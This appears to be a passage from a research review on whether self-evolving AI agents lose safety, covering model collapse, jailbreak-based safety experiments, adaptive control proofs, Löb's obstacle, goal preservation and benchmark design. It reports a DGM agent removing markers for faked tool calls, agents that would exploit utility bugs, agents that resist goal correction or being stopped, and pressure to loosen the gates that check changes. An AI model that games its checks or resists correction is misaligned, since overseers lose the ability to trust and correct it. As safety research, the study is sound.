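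A fixed filter can miss new or context-dependent harms that its rules don't cover, a serious limitation that Wang and colleagues point out. The filter is therefore evidence against the claim that isolated safety is impossible, but it doesn't show that isolated safety is easy. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) supports the stronger point by proving that, for one kind of controller, a check fixed at the start can reject every unsafe change while still accepting useful ones.

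Other researchers have also been more cautious than Wang and colleagues about what closed loops must do. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) considers agents that produce their own training data, evaluators and components. Ordinary statistical guarantees no longer certify anything about such a loop. But a bound that has lost its certificate may still hold, or it may weaken gradually or break, depending on the problem. Earlier work on predictions that influence what they predict even shows that a loop can settle down, provided each update shifts the system's own data by a small enough amount. (A loop can settle somewhere unsafe, so this is a result about stability only.)

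As Jiang points out, safety-oriented loops such as FailBank get their proposals from a teacher fixed before the loop starts, so their more hopeful results aren't evidence about agents that supply their own feedback.

### Models trained on their own output

The sampling part of the argument closely resembles older, more developed research on model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of generative models, each on data from earlier models. As *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts, the models gradually lost information about the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses the process as a random walk. Each generation estimates the previous one from a limited sample, so its parameters shift slightly at random, and nothing corrects the shifts. If the estimates are also biased, collapse happens faster. Similarly,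 the identity check drifts under plain resampling and falls much more predictably when the update rule is biased against it.

The most important case for the trilemma is when the training data also includes real data. Developers can add new real data in every generation, but this is an outside signal, so it ends isolation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites work in which this prevents collapse. Developers can also preserve isolation by keeping the original real data and adding each generation's output to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse occurred when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when data accumulated in this way.

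An accumulating dataset gets no new data from the outside world after the first generation. If the result carried over to safety, the refund agents could stay isolated and avoid collapse by retraining on their original safety examples along with their new transcripts. Safety would then be lost because the original examples were thrown away, which is a choice about the update rule.

However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews conflicting findings on how much accumulation helps. One group proved that training remains stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of clean data stays high. Another found that error levels off when each generation trains on a sample from the accumulated data. But Dohmatob and colleagues reported that collapse persists even with a mixture of real and synthetic data, and other researchers argue that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive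 Learning Without Collapse* cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that even when accumulation prevents collapse, too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Part of this disagreement is about words. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists four things that researchers have meant by "model collapse":

- error on test data that grows without limit
- outputs that shrink to one or a few types
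- outputs that become uniform, with every option about equally likely
- flaws from earlier models that later models amplify

If collapse means that error grows without limit, a model whose error levels off at a high value has not collapsed, though someone comparing it with a model trained on real data may still call it collapsed.

None of these definitions includes safety, so this research provides only limited evidence for or against the trilemma. A model could keep a low average error on ordinary text but stop refusing a kind of harmful request that comes up once in a thousand conversations, because such rare cases barely affect the average. It could also become dull and repetitive and still refuse every harmful request. The research does show that the sampling effect is real and depends heavily on what data the developers keep.

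### The closed-loop experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested the trilemma on two kinds of closed loop. (They interpret posts from Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, as further evidence.) All the agents in the loops used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. Each loop ran for 20 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over the agents.

One loop used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. It followed the *Dr. Zero* framework (2026), in which a questioner agent writes questions, a solver agent trains on them, and the solver's results are used to update the questioner. In the other loop, the agents discussed a topic and stored summaries of what they learned in memory.

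The researchers measured safety in two ways. They attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for text that gets a model to comply. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each attack succeeded, and the answers also received a harmfulness score from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The researchers also gave the agents TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions on subjects such as health and law to test whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods.

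In the reinforcement-learning loop, attacks succeeded increasingly often, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly fell. In the memory loop, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can spread and reinforce factual errors when they summarise each other's statements.

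These results are decent evidence that both loops, as the researchers built them, make this model less safe. The half-point increase in the harmfulness score is worth taking seriously, but the score was already 3.6 out of 5 near the start, so the attacks were producing quite harmful answers before the agents had evolved much.

Other researchers have found a similar decline with different self-evolution loops. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of three models from different families fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 training steps under two self-evolution algorithms, and had levelled off at 70 to 75% by the end. This supports the claim that self-evolving systems tend to lose safety, but because the rates levelled off, it is weak evidence that they would eventually reach zero.

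The experiment is much weaker as a test of the proof. The sampling argument is about maximum-likelihood training, which neither loop uses. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, so it can make a behaviour rarer even if the samples contain plenty of examples of it. The memory loop changes the agents' stored text, which can mislead a model even if no rare behaviour is missing from its training data. The reported attack and truthfulness scores also don't measure whether rare safe behaviours disappeared first, as the theory would predict.

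The design of *Dr. Zero* suggests another possible cause. *False Frontiers* (2026) points out that in the standard version of this loop, the solver scores the questions it will later train on. This link could let one agent's mistakes reinforce the other's, and *False Frontiers* tests ways to weaken it. Bad feedback might make such a loop deteriorate even if its samples miss nothing.

It's also unclear how isolated the reinforcement-learning loop was. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) describes the questioner in the original *Dr. Zero* as starting from fragments of documents and using search to develop harder questions. Documents written by people could contain information about human standards. If Wang and colleagues kept this feature, their loop took in outside text and still became less safe, which would suggest that contact with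 the outside world isn't enough to preserve safety.

The original *Dr. Zero* does show some of the narrowing that the theory relies on. In the smaller of its two versions, the solver's outputs became shorter and less varied during training. But *Dr. Zero* reports that both trends levelled off towards the end of the first iteration, so narrowing in one stage of training doesn't necessarily continue until most behaviours are gone.

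The biggest gap is that neither loop was compared with a version that had outside correction. Both were supposed to be isolated and both became less safe, but without that comparison we can't tell whether isolation caused the decline.

A better experiment would run three copies of the same loop. The first would run unchanged. In the second, people would add new safety corrections every round. The third would get the same number of safety examples each round, but from a fixed collection that people finished before the start. If only the new corrections preserved safety, that would be good evidence for the trilemma. If the old examples worked just as well, isolation wouldn't be the cause, and a society could avoid this loss of safety without further contact with people.

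## Conditions under which a system can change itself and stay safe

A single system that provably stays safe while it changes itself is enough to disprove the broadest impossibility claim. Control engineers, who design the mechanisms that keep an aircraft level or a furnace at the right temperature, have had such systems for decades, and the proof for the simplest ones takes only a few lines.

### A controller that rewrites its own gain

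Suppose a machine has one quantity $x$ that should stay at zero, such as an aircraft's deviation from its course. Left alone, the deviation changes at the rate $ax$, where $a$ is a fixed number that nobody knows. If $a$ is positive, any deviation grows exponentially. A controller can push on the machine with a force $u$, so that

$$x' = ax + u.$$

Engineers call the machine the plant. The controller pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, $u=-kx$, and the number $k$ is called the gain. This gives $x'=(a-k)x$, so the deviation shrinks if $k$ is greater than $a$ and grows if it is smaller. Since nobody knows $a$, any fixed gain is a gamble. An adaptive controller raises its own gain for as long as there is a deviation:

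$$k' = g\,x^2,$$

where $g$ is a positive number that sets how fast it adapts. To show that this works, choose any positive number $c$, let $k^*=a+c$, and define

$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}.$$

$V$ combines the size of the deviation with the distance between the current gain and one that would work. The controller never needs to know $k^*$, which appears only in the proof. Over time, $V$ changes at the rate

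$$V' = x\,x' + \frac{(k-k^*)\,k'}{g} = (a-k)x^2+(k-k^*)x^2=(a-k^*)x^2=-c\,x^2.$$

The changing gain $k$ cancels out. $V$ can therefore never rise, which means that neither the deviation nor the gain can run away. Because $V$ also can't fall below zero, the deviation has to die out. (A function that does this job in a proof is called a Lyapunov function.)

For example, let $a=1$ and $g=1$, and start with a deviation of 1 and a gain of 0. The deviation grows to about 1.41 before the gain is large enough to reduce it, then shrinks towards zero while the gain levels off at about 2.41. Freezing the controller at the start would be the dangerous choice here, because the deviation would then grow more than 22,000-fold in ten units of time.

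The controller is a self-evolving system in complete isolation, so self-change and isolation don't always rule out safety. But it differs greatly from a society of language-model agents because it changes only one number, using a rule it can't alter.

"Stable" is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. If the plant had $a=10$, the deviation would reach about 10 before it came down. The proof guarantees that it comes down, but someone who doesn't know $a$ can't predict how large it will get, and an aircraft may hit something before the deviation shrinks.

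The choice of update rule matters even in this simple case. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that an early method from 1958, the MIT rule, moved the controller's setting in whatever direction reduced the current error. This could make a system unstable, especially if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. From the 1960s, researchers started deriving update rules from functions like $V$ instead. In hindsight, the MIT rule accounted for the error but not for the other term of $V$, the distance of the setting from a good one.

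### When the model leaves something out

The proof assumes that the plant follows $x'=ax+u$. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls this kind of assumption the ideal case, in which the real plant is one of the models the designers considered. Real plants often don't match any of those models, because designers leave out details such as the delay in a motor's response or the bending of a wing to keep the model simple.

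In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers couldn't rely on the adaptive controllers of the time, because the physical system "will eventually become unstable". They reasoned that a model of a physical system always omits some fast dynamics, and that nobody can shut out every disturbance, such as the hum of mains electricity.

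The simple controller above shows how these combine. Add a small constant push $d$ to the plant, like a steady side wind. The deviation now settles near $d/(k-a)$ instead of zero, so $x^2$ never vanishes and the gain creeps upwards forever, with

$$(k-a)^3\approx 3g\,d^2\,t.$$

With $g=d=1$, the gain exceeds $a$ by about 14 after 1,000 units of time. This is harmless in the ideal plant, where a higher gain always helps. But if the plant responds with a lag, a strong correction can arrive after the deviation has reversed and make it worse.

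Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, repeated a well-known example from Rohrs and colleagues. The designers' model describes a simple, stable plant, but the real plant has an extra lag, and any fixed gain above about 17 makes it unstable. The controller started with a gain of 0.65 and had to follow a command that oscillated about 2.6 times a second. The system became unstable without a limit on the gain, but everything stayed bounded when the limit was set at 16.7. The gain took 1,377.5 seconds, or about 23 minutes, to reach that limit, so a ten-minute test would have ended long before the danger appeared. When the command oscillated at half that speed, the gain never got high enough for the limit to matter.

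This is good evidence for a version of the distinctiveness claim. Rohrs and colleagues point out that disturbances can destabilise an adaptive controller but don't affect whether an ordinary fixed linear one is stable. In the replayed example, a controller with its gain fixed at 1 would have stayed stable throughout. Their case against all the adaptive controllers of the time is a little less secure. They proved that the mechanism adjusting the gain can amplify some signals without limit, but they call the argument from there to instability "somewhat heuristic" and support it with simulations. The editor who introduced the journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) noted that the work had already caused years of discussion among control researchers.

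In response to that discussion, some researchers required commands varied enough for the controller to learn the plant properly, and others changed the update rule, as the cap on the gain does. Hussain and colleagues prove that with the cap in place the system stays bounded whatever command it follows, as long as the designers know how large $a$ could be and the omitted dynamics are of a kind that remains stable at the cap. Designers therefore still have to know something about the dynamics they left out of the model. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly says that guarantees across the field stop covering every starting condition once researchers allow for omitted dynamics and for limits on the plant's state and inputs.

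Engineers can also keep a simple, fixed controller in reserve. They verify that it can recover from any state within a certain range, and a monitor hands control to it before the plant leaves that range. The adaptive controller then needs no proof of its own, which helps if it is too complicated to analyse. But verifying the reserve controller and its range also depends on a model of the plant, so a lag omitted from the model can still make the verification wrong. The method also requires a safe fallback. This is easy for the refund agent, which can stop paying and pass the customer to a person, but harder for an aircraft, which can't simply stop.

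### A machine that must prove its rewrites

An adaptive controller changes a few settings and leaves the rest of itself alone. The Gödel machine, the theoretical program whose proofs the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaced with tests, can rewrite any part of its code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility function, which is a formula that scores how well things go. Part of the code is a proof searcher. It works through possible proofs until one establishes, for some rewrite, that

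$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{rewrite now}]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{keep searching}].$$

Here $U$ is the utility the machine collects from then on. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so when the machine accepts a rewrite, it has proved that it has nothing to gain by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal. The machine can rewrite any part of its code. According to his essay *2006* (2007), it may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that this increases utility.

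The guarantee is only as good as the utility function and the axioms. If a company gave the refund agent this design and defined utility as the average star rating, the agent might produce a flawless proof that it should hand out more refunds. Similarly, if the axioms leave out a plant's lag, proofs based on them are unreliable for that plant.

Proofs may also be impossible to get. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), also by Schmidhuber, argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This argument covers only provably useful rewrites, and people often make useful changes without proving anything, as does the DGM. Nobody can write down axioms that imply how a language model will treat next month's customers. A refund agent that required proof before each change would therefore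 probably never change, which would make it as safe as a frozen system but no more capable.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Logic limits what a self-modifying machine can prove about itself, even if its axioms are perfect. The problem arises when an agent builds a successor, or rewrites itself into one, and the successor is meant to keep the original agent's goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent "tiling itself", with each generation like another tile in the same pattern.

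Let $T$ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\to P),\ \text{ then } T\vdash P.$$

The formula $\Box P\to P$ means that if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this about its own proofs only when it can already prove $P$. For example, if $T$ could prove the formula for $0=1$, then $T$ would also prove $0=1$.

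*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) explains what this means for a self-modifying agent. Suppose an agent acts only when $T$ proves the action safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since otherwise it wouldn't need the successor. It therefore needs a general argument that the successor will act only if $T$ proves the action safe, and so whatever it does will be safe. The last step of that argument is $\Box P\to P$, where $P$ is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can take that step only for actions that $T$ already proves safe, and it would have to find those proofs one by one.

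The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a strong enough system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But then each generation has to reason with a weaker system than the last, and a chain that starts with limited strength eventually runs out of it.

The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, but it doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. In this example, the successor follows exactly the same safety rule as the original. The obstacle therefore mainly supports the view that changing a system makes its safety harder to verify.

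One reply is that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because they can be highly confident in a successor without having a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would keep their properties over time. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, so this reply has some mathematical support but is still at an early stage.

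Another reply is to require a weaker guarantee. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that the agent only needs to prove that its successor won't act without a proof of safety in $T$, and won't build a successor that lacks this restriction. An agent may well be able to prove this, because it concerns the procedure the successor follows, not whether the results are good. The drawback, as the commenter acknowledges, is that no generation could improve its basic logic. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly proposes keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while letting everything below it become very powerful. These are informal suggestions without proofs, but developers already build some self-evolving systems this way, including the DGM.

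### Would an agent want to keep its goal?

Checking successors is easier if the agent already aims to build ones that share its goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to turn their goals into a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a system meant to play both chess and checkers. The system has to decide which to play at any moment, and a utility function assigns a value to each.

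Omohundro argues that an agent will try to keep its current goal. An agent that wants to win at chess expects to win more games if its future self also wants to win at chess, so changing that goal would be bad by its current standards. He presents such drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for exceptions. For instance, an agent that others can blackmail might serve its current goal better by switching to one that makes it refuse all threats, provided the blackmailers can see that it has switched.

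In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future. They imagine a chess-playing agent, rewarded for winning, that finds a bug letting it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on which goal it uses to judge future events and whether it realises that changing itself will change how it acts.

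Suppose that the agent expects to score 0.6 per step if it goes on playing properly, and 0.1 per step by its original goal if it stops caring about chess. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant score is worth ten times its value per step. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would then value the two options like this:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves from | Keep the goal | Use the bug |
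|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either its present or its future self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its future self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes that no change it makes will affect how it plays, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not change its goal.

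Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later changes into will also act optimally as measured by the original goal. They admit that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is defined as expected performance measured by that goal. Less obviously, the result holds for all optimal policies, however they break ties, whereas an earlier result had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

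The theorem assumes a perfect planner that knows the consequences of each modification, and self-evolving agents in use today fall far short of this. The refund agent most resembles the ignorant kind. It stores a conversation without predicting how the text will affect its later decisions, so it has no reason to avoid storing a memory that will mislead it.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the evidence for its score. The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chessboard program so that it appears to win. Similarly, the DGM agent removed the markers for detecting faked tool calls.

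An agent that reliably keeps its goal is safe only if the goal was right to begin with. If the designers specified the goal badly and try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it refuses to use the bug. It may also stop itself from exploring or learning better values if either would lower its expected score under the original goal.

### When learning guarantees survive self-change

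A self-evolving agent usually tests its changes in a limited number of trials, so a change may look good only because it happens to suit those trials. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that can change what it is able to learn can still learn reliably.

They consider a learner that chooses a rule from a class of rules. In one example, the inputs are points on a line, and the class contains every rule that answers "yes" where some polynomial of up to a given degree is positive and "no" elsewhere. The learner can change itself by allowing polynomials of a higher degree, which lets it fit more complicated patterns.

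The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ it is $d+1$. If a class has a VC dimension of 100, there are 100 points for which, whatever the answers are, even random ones, some rule in the class fits them perfectly. A perfect fit to those points is therefore no evidence that the rule will be right on others.

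A class is learnable, in the sense that Wang, Dorchen and Jin use, if enough examples guarantee a good result whatever the source of the data. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there must be a number of examples after which the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all rules that the agent could ever reach by following its own policy for changing itself. They prove that $\mathcal{G}$ is learnable if and only if there is a finite number $K$ such that

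$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G})\le K.$$

The limit has to apply to all the rules the agent could reach by changing itself, not only to those each version can express. For example, a version that can express only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that could switch between all such versions could reach every possible rule, and the VC dimension of that whole set would be unlimited.

By this theorem, whether an agent can change itself and still learn reliably depends on how far the changes can go. To keep learning reliable, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two requirements for accepting a change. It must reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, and the new version must stay within a family of rules that the designers fixed beforehand and whose VC dimension is at most $K$. The term $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance error from the choice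 of validation examples, and $\tau$ is the minimum real improvement that the designers require. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$.

This has a consequence for claims about endless self-improvement. If $R_0$ is the initial error and $R^*$ is the lowest error possible within the family, the number of accepted changes can be at most

$$\frac{R_0-R^*}{\tau}.$$

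If an agent starts with an error of 30% and the best rule in its family has an error of 10%, it can make at most 20 changes when each must reduce its error by one percentage point. After that it has to stop, unless the designers relax the limits. So these gates don't directly contradict the self-evolution trilemma, which concerns systems that never stop changing.

The gates can also be very strict. Leaving out constant factors, $\varepsilon_V$ is about $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta_V))/n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta_V$ is the accepted chance that those examples are misleading. With $K=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta_V=0.05$, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.10. A change would then have to reduce the validation error by more than 20 percentage points, so the agent in the example would hardly ever change. With a million validation examples, that 20-point threshold falls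 to about two points.

This theorem is not enough to make a system safe. It limits only the error that the designers measure, so a refund agent could pass both gates while getting better at predicting which replies earn five stars. The proofs also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that becomes known for easy refunds will attract different customers, which breaks that assumption.

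Losing the guarantee doesn't mean the agent will fail, either. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. They also demonstrate that an agent can keep changing itself until learning breaks down, but that agent's utility directly rewards extra flexibility. Few developers would reward that on purpose, although an agent could drift the same way if larger versions kept scoring better on its tests.

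### What the guarantees have in common

All these guarantees depend on something staying fixed while the rest of the system changes, starting with the criterion of success. That criterion is a deviation of zero for the adaptive controller, a utility function for the Gödel machine, the original goal for the realistic agent, and an error rate for the gates. None of the proofs shows that its criterion is good.

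The proofs also rely on a model of the environment. The Rohrs example shows the risk of this most clearly, because the update rule worked exactly as designed and the system still became unstable. No model comparable to $x'=ax+u$ exists for a language-model agent that deals with the public, so the proofs don't apply to it, however sensible its update rule looks.

The system must also be unable to weaken the check on its changes. The adaptive controller changes its gain but can't change the rule for adjusting it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this requirement "gate integrity": the gates must stay fixed, or any change to them must preserve the same limit. They point out that an agent rewarded for improving itself may be under pressure to loosen the gates. They also note that guarding the gates with further gates only moves the problem up a level, and they don't claim to have solved it. The Gödel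 machine is more permissive, since it can replace its own proof searcher, but only after the existing searcher has approved the replacement. The realistic agent has no separate check and relies on its own foresight instead.

The DGM meets some of these conditions because its agents can't edit the benchmark or the way it picks parents. But it has no model that anyone could use to prove that a high score means safe behaviour.

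## How to compare a self-evolving agent with a frozen one

No proof covers a language-model agent that deals with the public, so the only way to find out whether such an agent becomes less safe is to test it. Measuring its safety when it starts work and again after it has been changing itself for a while can show whether it got worse, but not why. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 4% of test customers in January and 9% in March, and its memory has grown a lot in between. The larger memory could have caused the increase, but so could several other things.

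### What else can lower a safety score

Chance is another possible explanation for a difference in scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The success rates of the same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Tiny differences early in a run grow as the agent builds on its own earlier text. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next thought slightly differently, searched in a different place, and fixed the bug in only one run. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more than the average does. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026),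 one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Refusals also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got a different verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) at least once. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5 to 12%, and a little of that came from inconsistent grading by the AI judge. Because verdicts flip in both directions, the changes largely cancel out when a tester averages over many requests, but not when the tester keeps only the requests that flipped from safe to unsafe.

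A longer prompt can also change how a model behaves. Many agents with a memory paste stored records into the prompt, so an agent with more stored experience may be reading a much longer text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of them to about 40%, while the refusal rate of Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell by at least half. Neither model had changed itself at all. (GPT-4.1-nano also did half as well on harmless tasks, so its extra refusals may have been confusion more than caution.)

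The tasks may also have become harder. If the March test uses recent customers, it might include more people with missing receipts and confusing stories than the January test did. A frozen agent might have wrongly paid 9% of them too.

Finally, retraining an agent's model can make it less safe as a side effect, whether the agent or a developer runs the training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that customers who fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data can erode its safe behaviour even if the data is benign. A developer who retrained the refund agent by hand on polite, accurate customer emails could therefore also make it less safe.

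### Building the comparison

The comparison needs a frozen copy of the self-evolving agent, with the same model and the same starting memory, tools and instructions. Both agents take the same tests with the same settings, so they face equally difficult customers.

But the frozen copy has a shorter prompt and knows nothing about the other agent's customers. A further agent can separate the effect of the experience from the effect of the lasting update. This agent writes nothing to its memory, but during each test its prompt contains the raw records of the conversations and ratings that the evolving agent learned from. (If it worked through the conversations and then forgot them, it would just be the frozen copy again.) Let $p_E$, $p_X$ and $p_F$ be the failure rates of the evolving agent, the agent with the raw records and the frozen agent. Then

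$$p_E-p_F=(p_E-p_X)+(p_X-p_F).$$

The last bracket measures the effect of having the experience in the prompt, including the effect of a longer prompt. The other bracket measures the effect of how the update rule processed that experience. If the refund agent has summarized fifty conversations as "customers are happiest when offered a refund", $p_E-p_X$ measures how much harm that summary does beyond the conversations themselves. This method is only practical while the records fit in the prompt.

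*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower control of this kind. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, yet they became less safe. To test whether the longer prompt was the cause, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on 100 harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with the experience, but only to 38% with the longer instructions. Across five models and two test sets, all ten attack success rates rose with the experience, but stayed within about three percentage points of their starting values with the longer instructions.

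This is good evidence that the content of the experience matters, not only the length of the prompt. But the control wasn't quite neutral, because the added text included "clarifications, and constraints", which may have made the agents slightly more careful than irrelevant text would have. On household tasks, two of the five models became a little safer with the longer instructions than they had been at the start.

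Zhao and colleagues also tested agents whose memory was filled in advance and then fixed. On the browser tasks, these agents lost about as much safety as agents whose memory kept growing. With GPT-4o, for instance, the attack success rate reached 50% with a fixed memory and 51% with a growing one. This suggests that the danger in these agents comes from acting on stored experience, whether or not they keep adding to it. However, the two kinds of agent also differed in what they stored and how many tasks they learned from.

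To test whether it matters that the agent learns from *itself*, the comparison needs an agent with the same update rule and number of updates that learns from data it didn't produce. The refund agent, for example, could learn from conversations held by human staff. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a test of this kind that updated a model's weights. It compares fine-tuning on benign answers written by people with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety much less. With one of the two question sets, it made the model safer at first, though the model ended slightly less safe than it began.

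In this experiment, the harm came mostly from unfamiliar content, not from training on the model's own output. This doesn't settle whether such training harms self-evolving agents, because the experiment didn't reward some of the model's answers and discard the others. A refund agent that trains only on its five-star conversations is also training on its own output, but on a selection that favours refunds.

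Another agent should evolve as before but receive outside correction. A person or a separate program checks its changes against the refund policy, using a method that defenders of the merely-dynamic claim have accepted beforehand. The test must also measure ordinary work, because looking only at harmful requests would miss any decline in it. Zhao and colleagues exposed agents to some harmful tasks and manually controlled what the agents stored from them. When the agents stored refusals, the attack success rate rose much less, but they also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

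All of these agents need repeated runs, and each run has to include the whole evolution. Asking one evolved agent the same questions ten times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether it would have learned the same lessons from a slightly different first week. For fixed agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they saw, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. Self-evolving agents probably need more, because chance affects what they learn as well as what they do.

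Testers should choose the tasks, define failure and set the time of the test before they see any results. Zhao and colleagues checked safety every 10 or 20 steps, which is a good way to see whether a loss of safety levels off. But someone who checks thirteen times and reports the worst result will find a loss even in an agent whose safety only fluctuates. Testing should also continue after the agent starts changing again. Chen and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in the 683 papers they reviewed.

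### What each result would show

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The evolving agent fails no more often than the frozen one, and in the same ways | None of the four claims | Distinctiveness, for this system and these tasks |
| The evolving agent fails more often than the frozen one, and so does the agent with the raw records | Distinctiveness, but only because storage carries the experience into later tasks | None |
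| The evolving agent fails more often than the frozen one, and so does the agent updated on other data | Distinctiveness for updates in general, but not for learning from oneself | None |
| The evolving agent fails more often than all three of these | Distinctiveness, strongly | None |
| The evolving agent becomes less safe, but the corrected one doesn't | Distinctiveness and the merely-dynamic claim | Impossibility, only if a proof also rules out a later loss |
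| The corrected agent becomes less safe under an update rule, feedback and checks that defenders accepted beforehand | Distinctiveness, if the frozen agent doesn't get worse | The merely-dynamic claim |
| Most systems in a fair sample become less safe than their frozen copies, without special precautions | Tendency | None |
| Most systems in that sample stay about as safe as they began | None of the four claims | Tendency |

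A comparison on one product can't establish the tendency claim, however careful it is.

### SEABench as a worked case

Das and colleagues built SEABench partly because earlier misevolution experiments had compared overall failure rates without showing that self-evolution caused the individual failures. They gave each agent a personal assistant's simulated workspace with 89 files, including emails, calendars, bank records and health records, for a fictional user called Alice. The model's weights never changed. In any one sequence, the agent could change only one of three things: its instructions, the way it handled memory, or its tools and skills.

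Each sequence aims at one changeable part, one area of life (such as professional work or household administration) and one kind of harm. There are four kinds of harm:

- revealing private information that the recipient doesn't need
- carrying information or rules into a setting where they don't belong
- stating guesses as facts
- weakening a safeguard, such as a requirement to ask before acting

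Das and colleagues built 48 sequences, one for each combination of three parts, four areas and four harms. Each sequence has five tasks on which the agent may evolve and five safety tests, for 480 tasks in all. The agent gets at most three attempts at each evolution task and learns how well it did. Das and colleagues then switch evolution off and give the safety tests to both the evolved agent and its frozen twin. They ran all the sequences with three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

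The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks in the safety tests, compared with 35.7% for the frozen ones. But they failed on safety in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9%), while the frozen agents had no safety failures.

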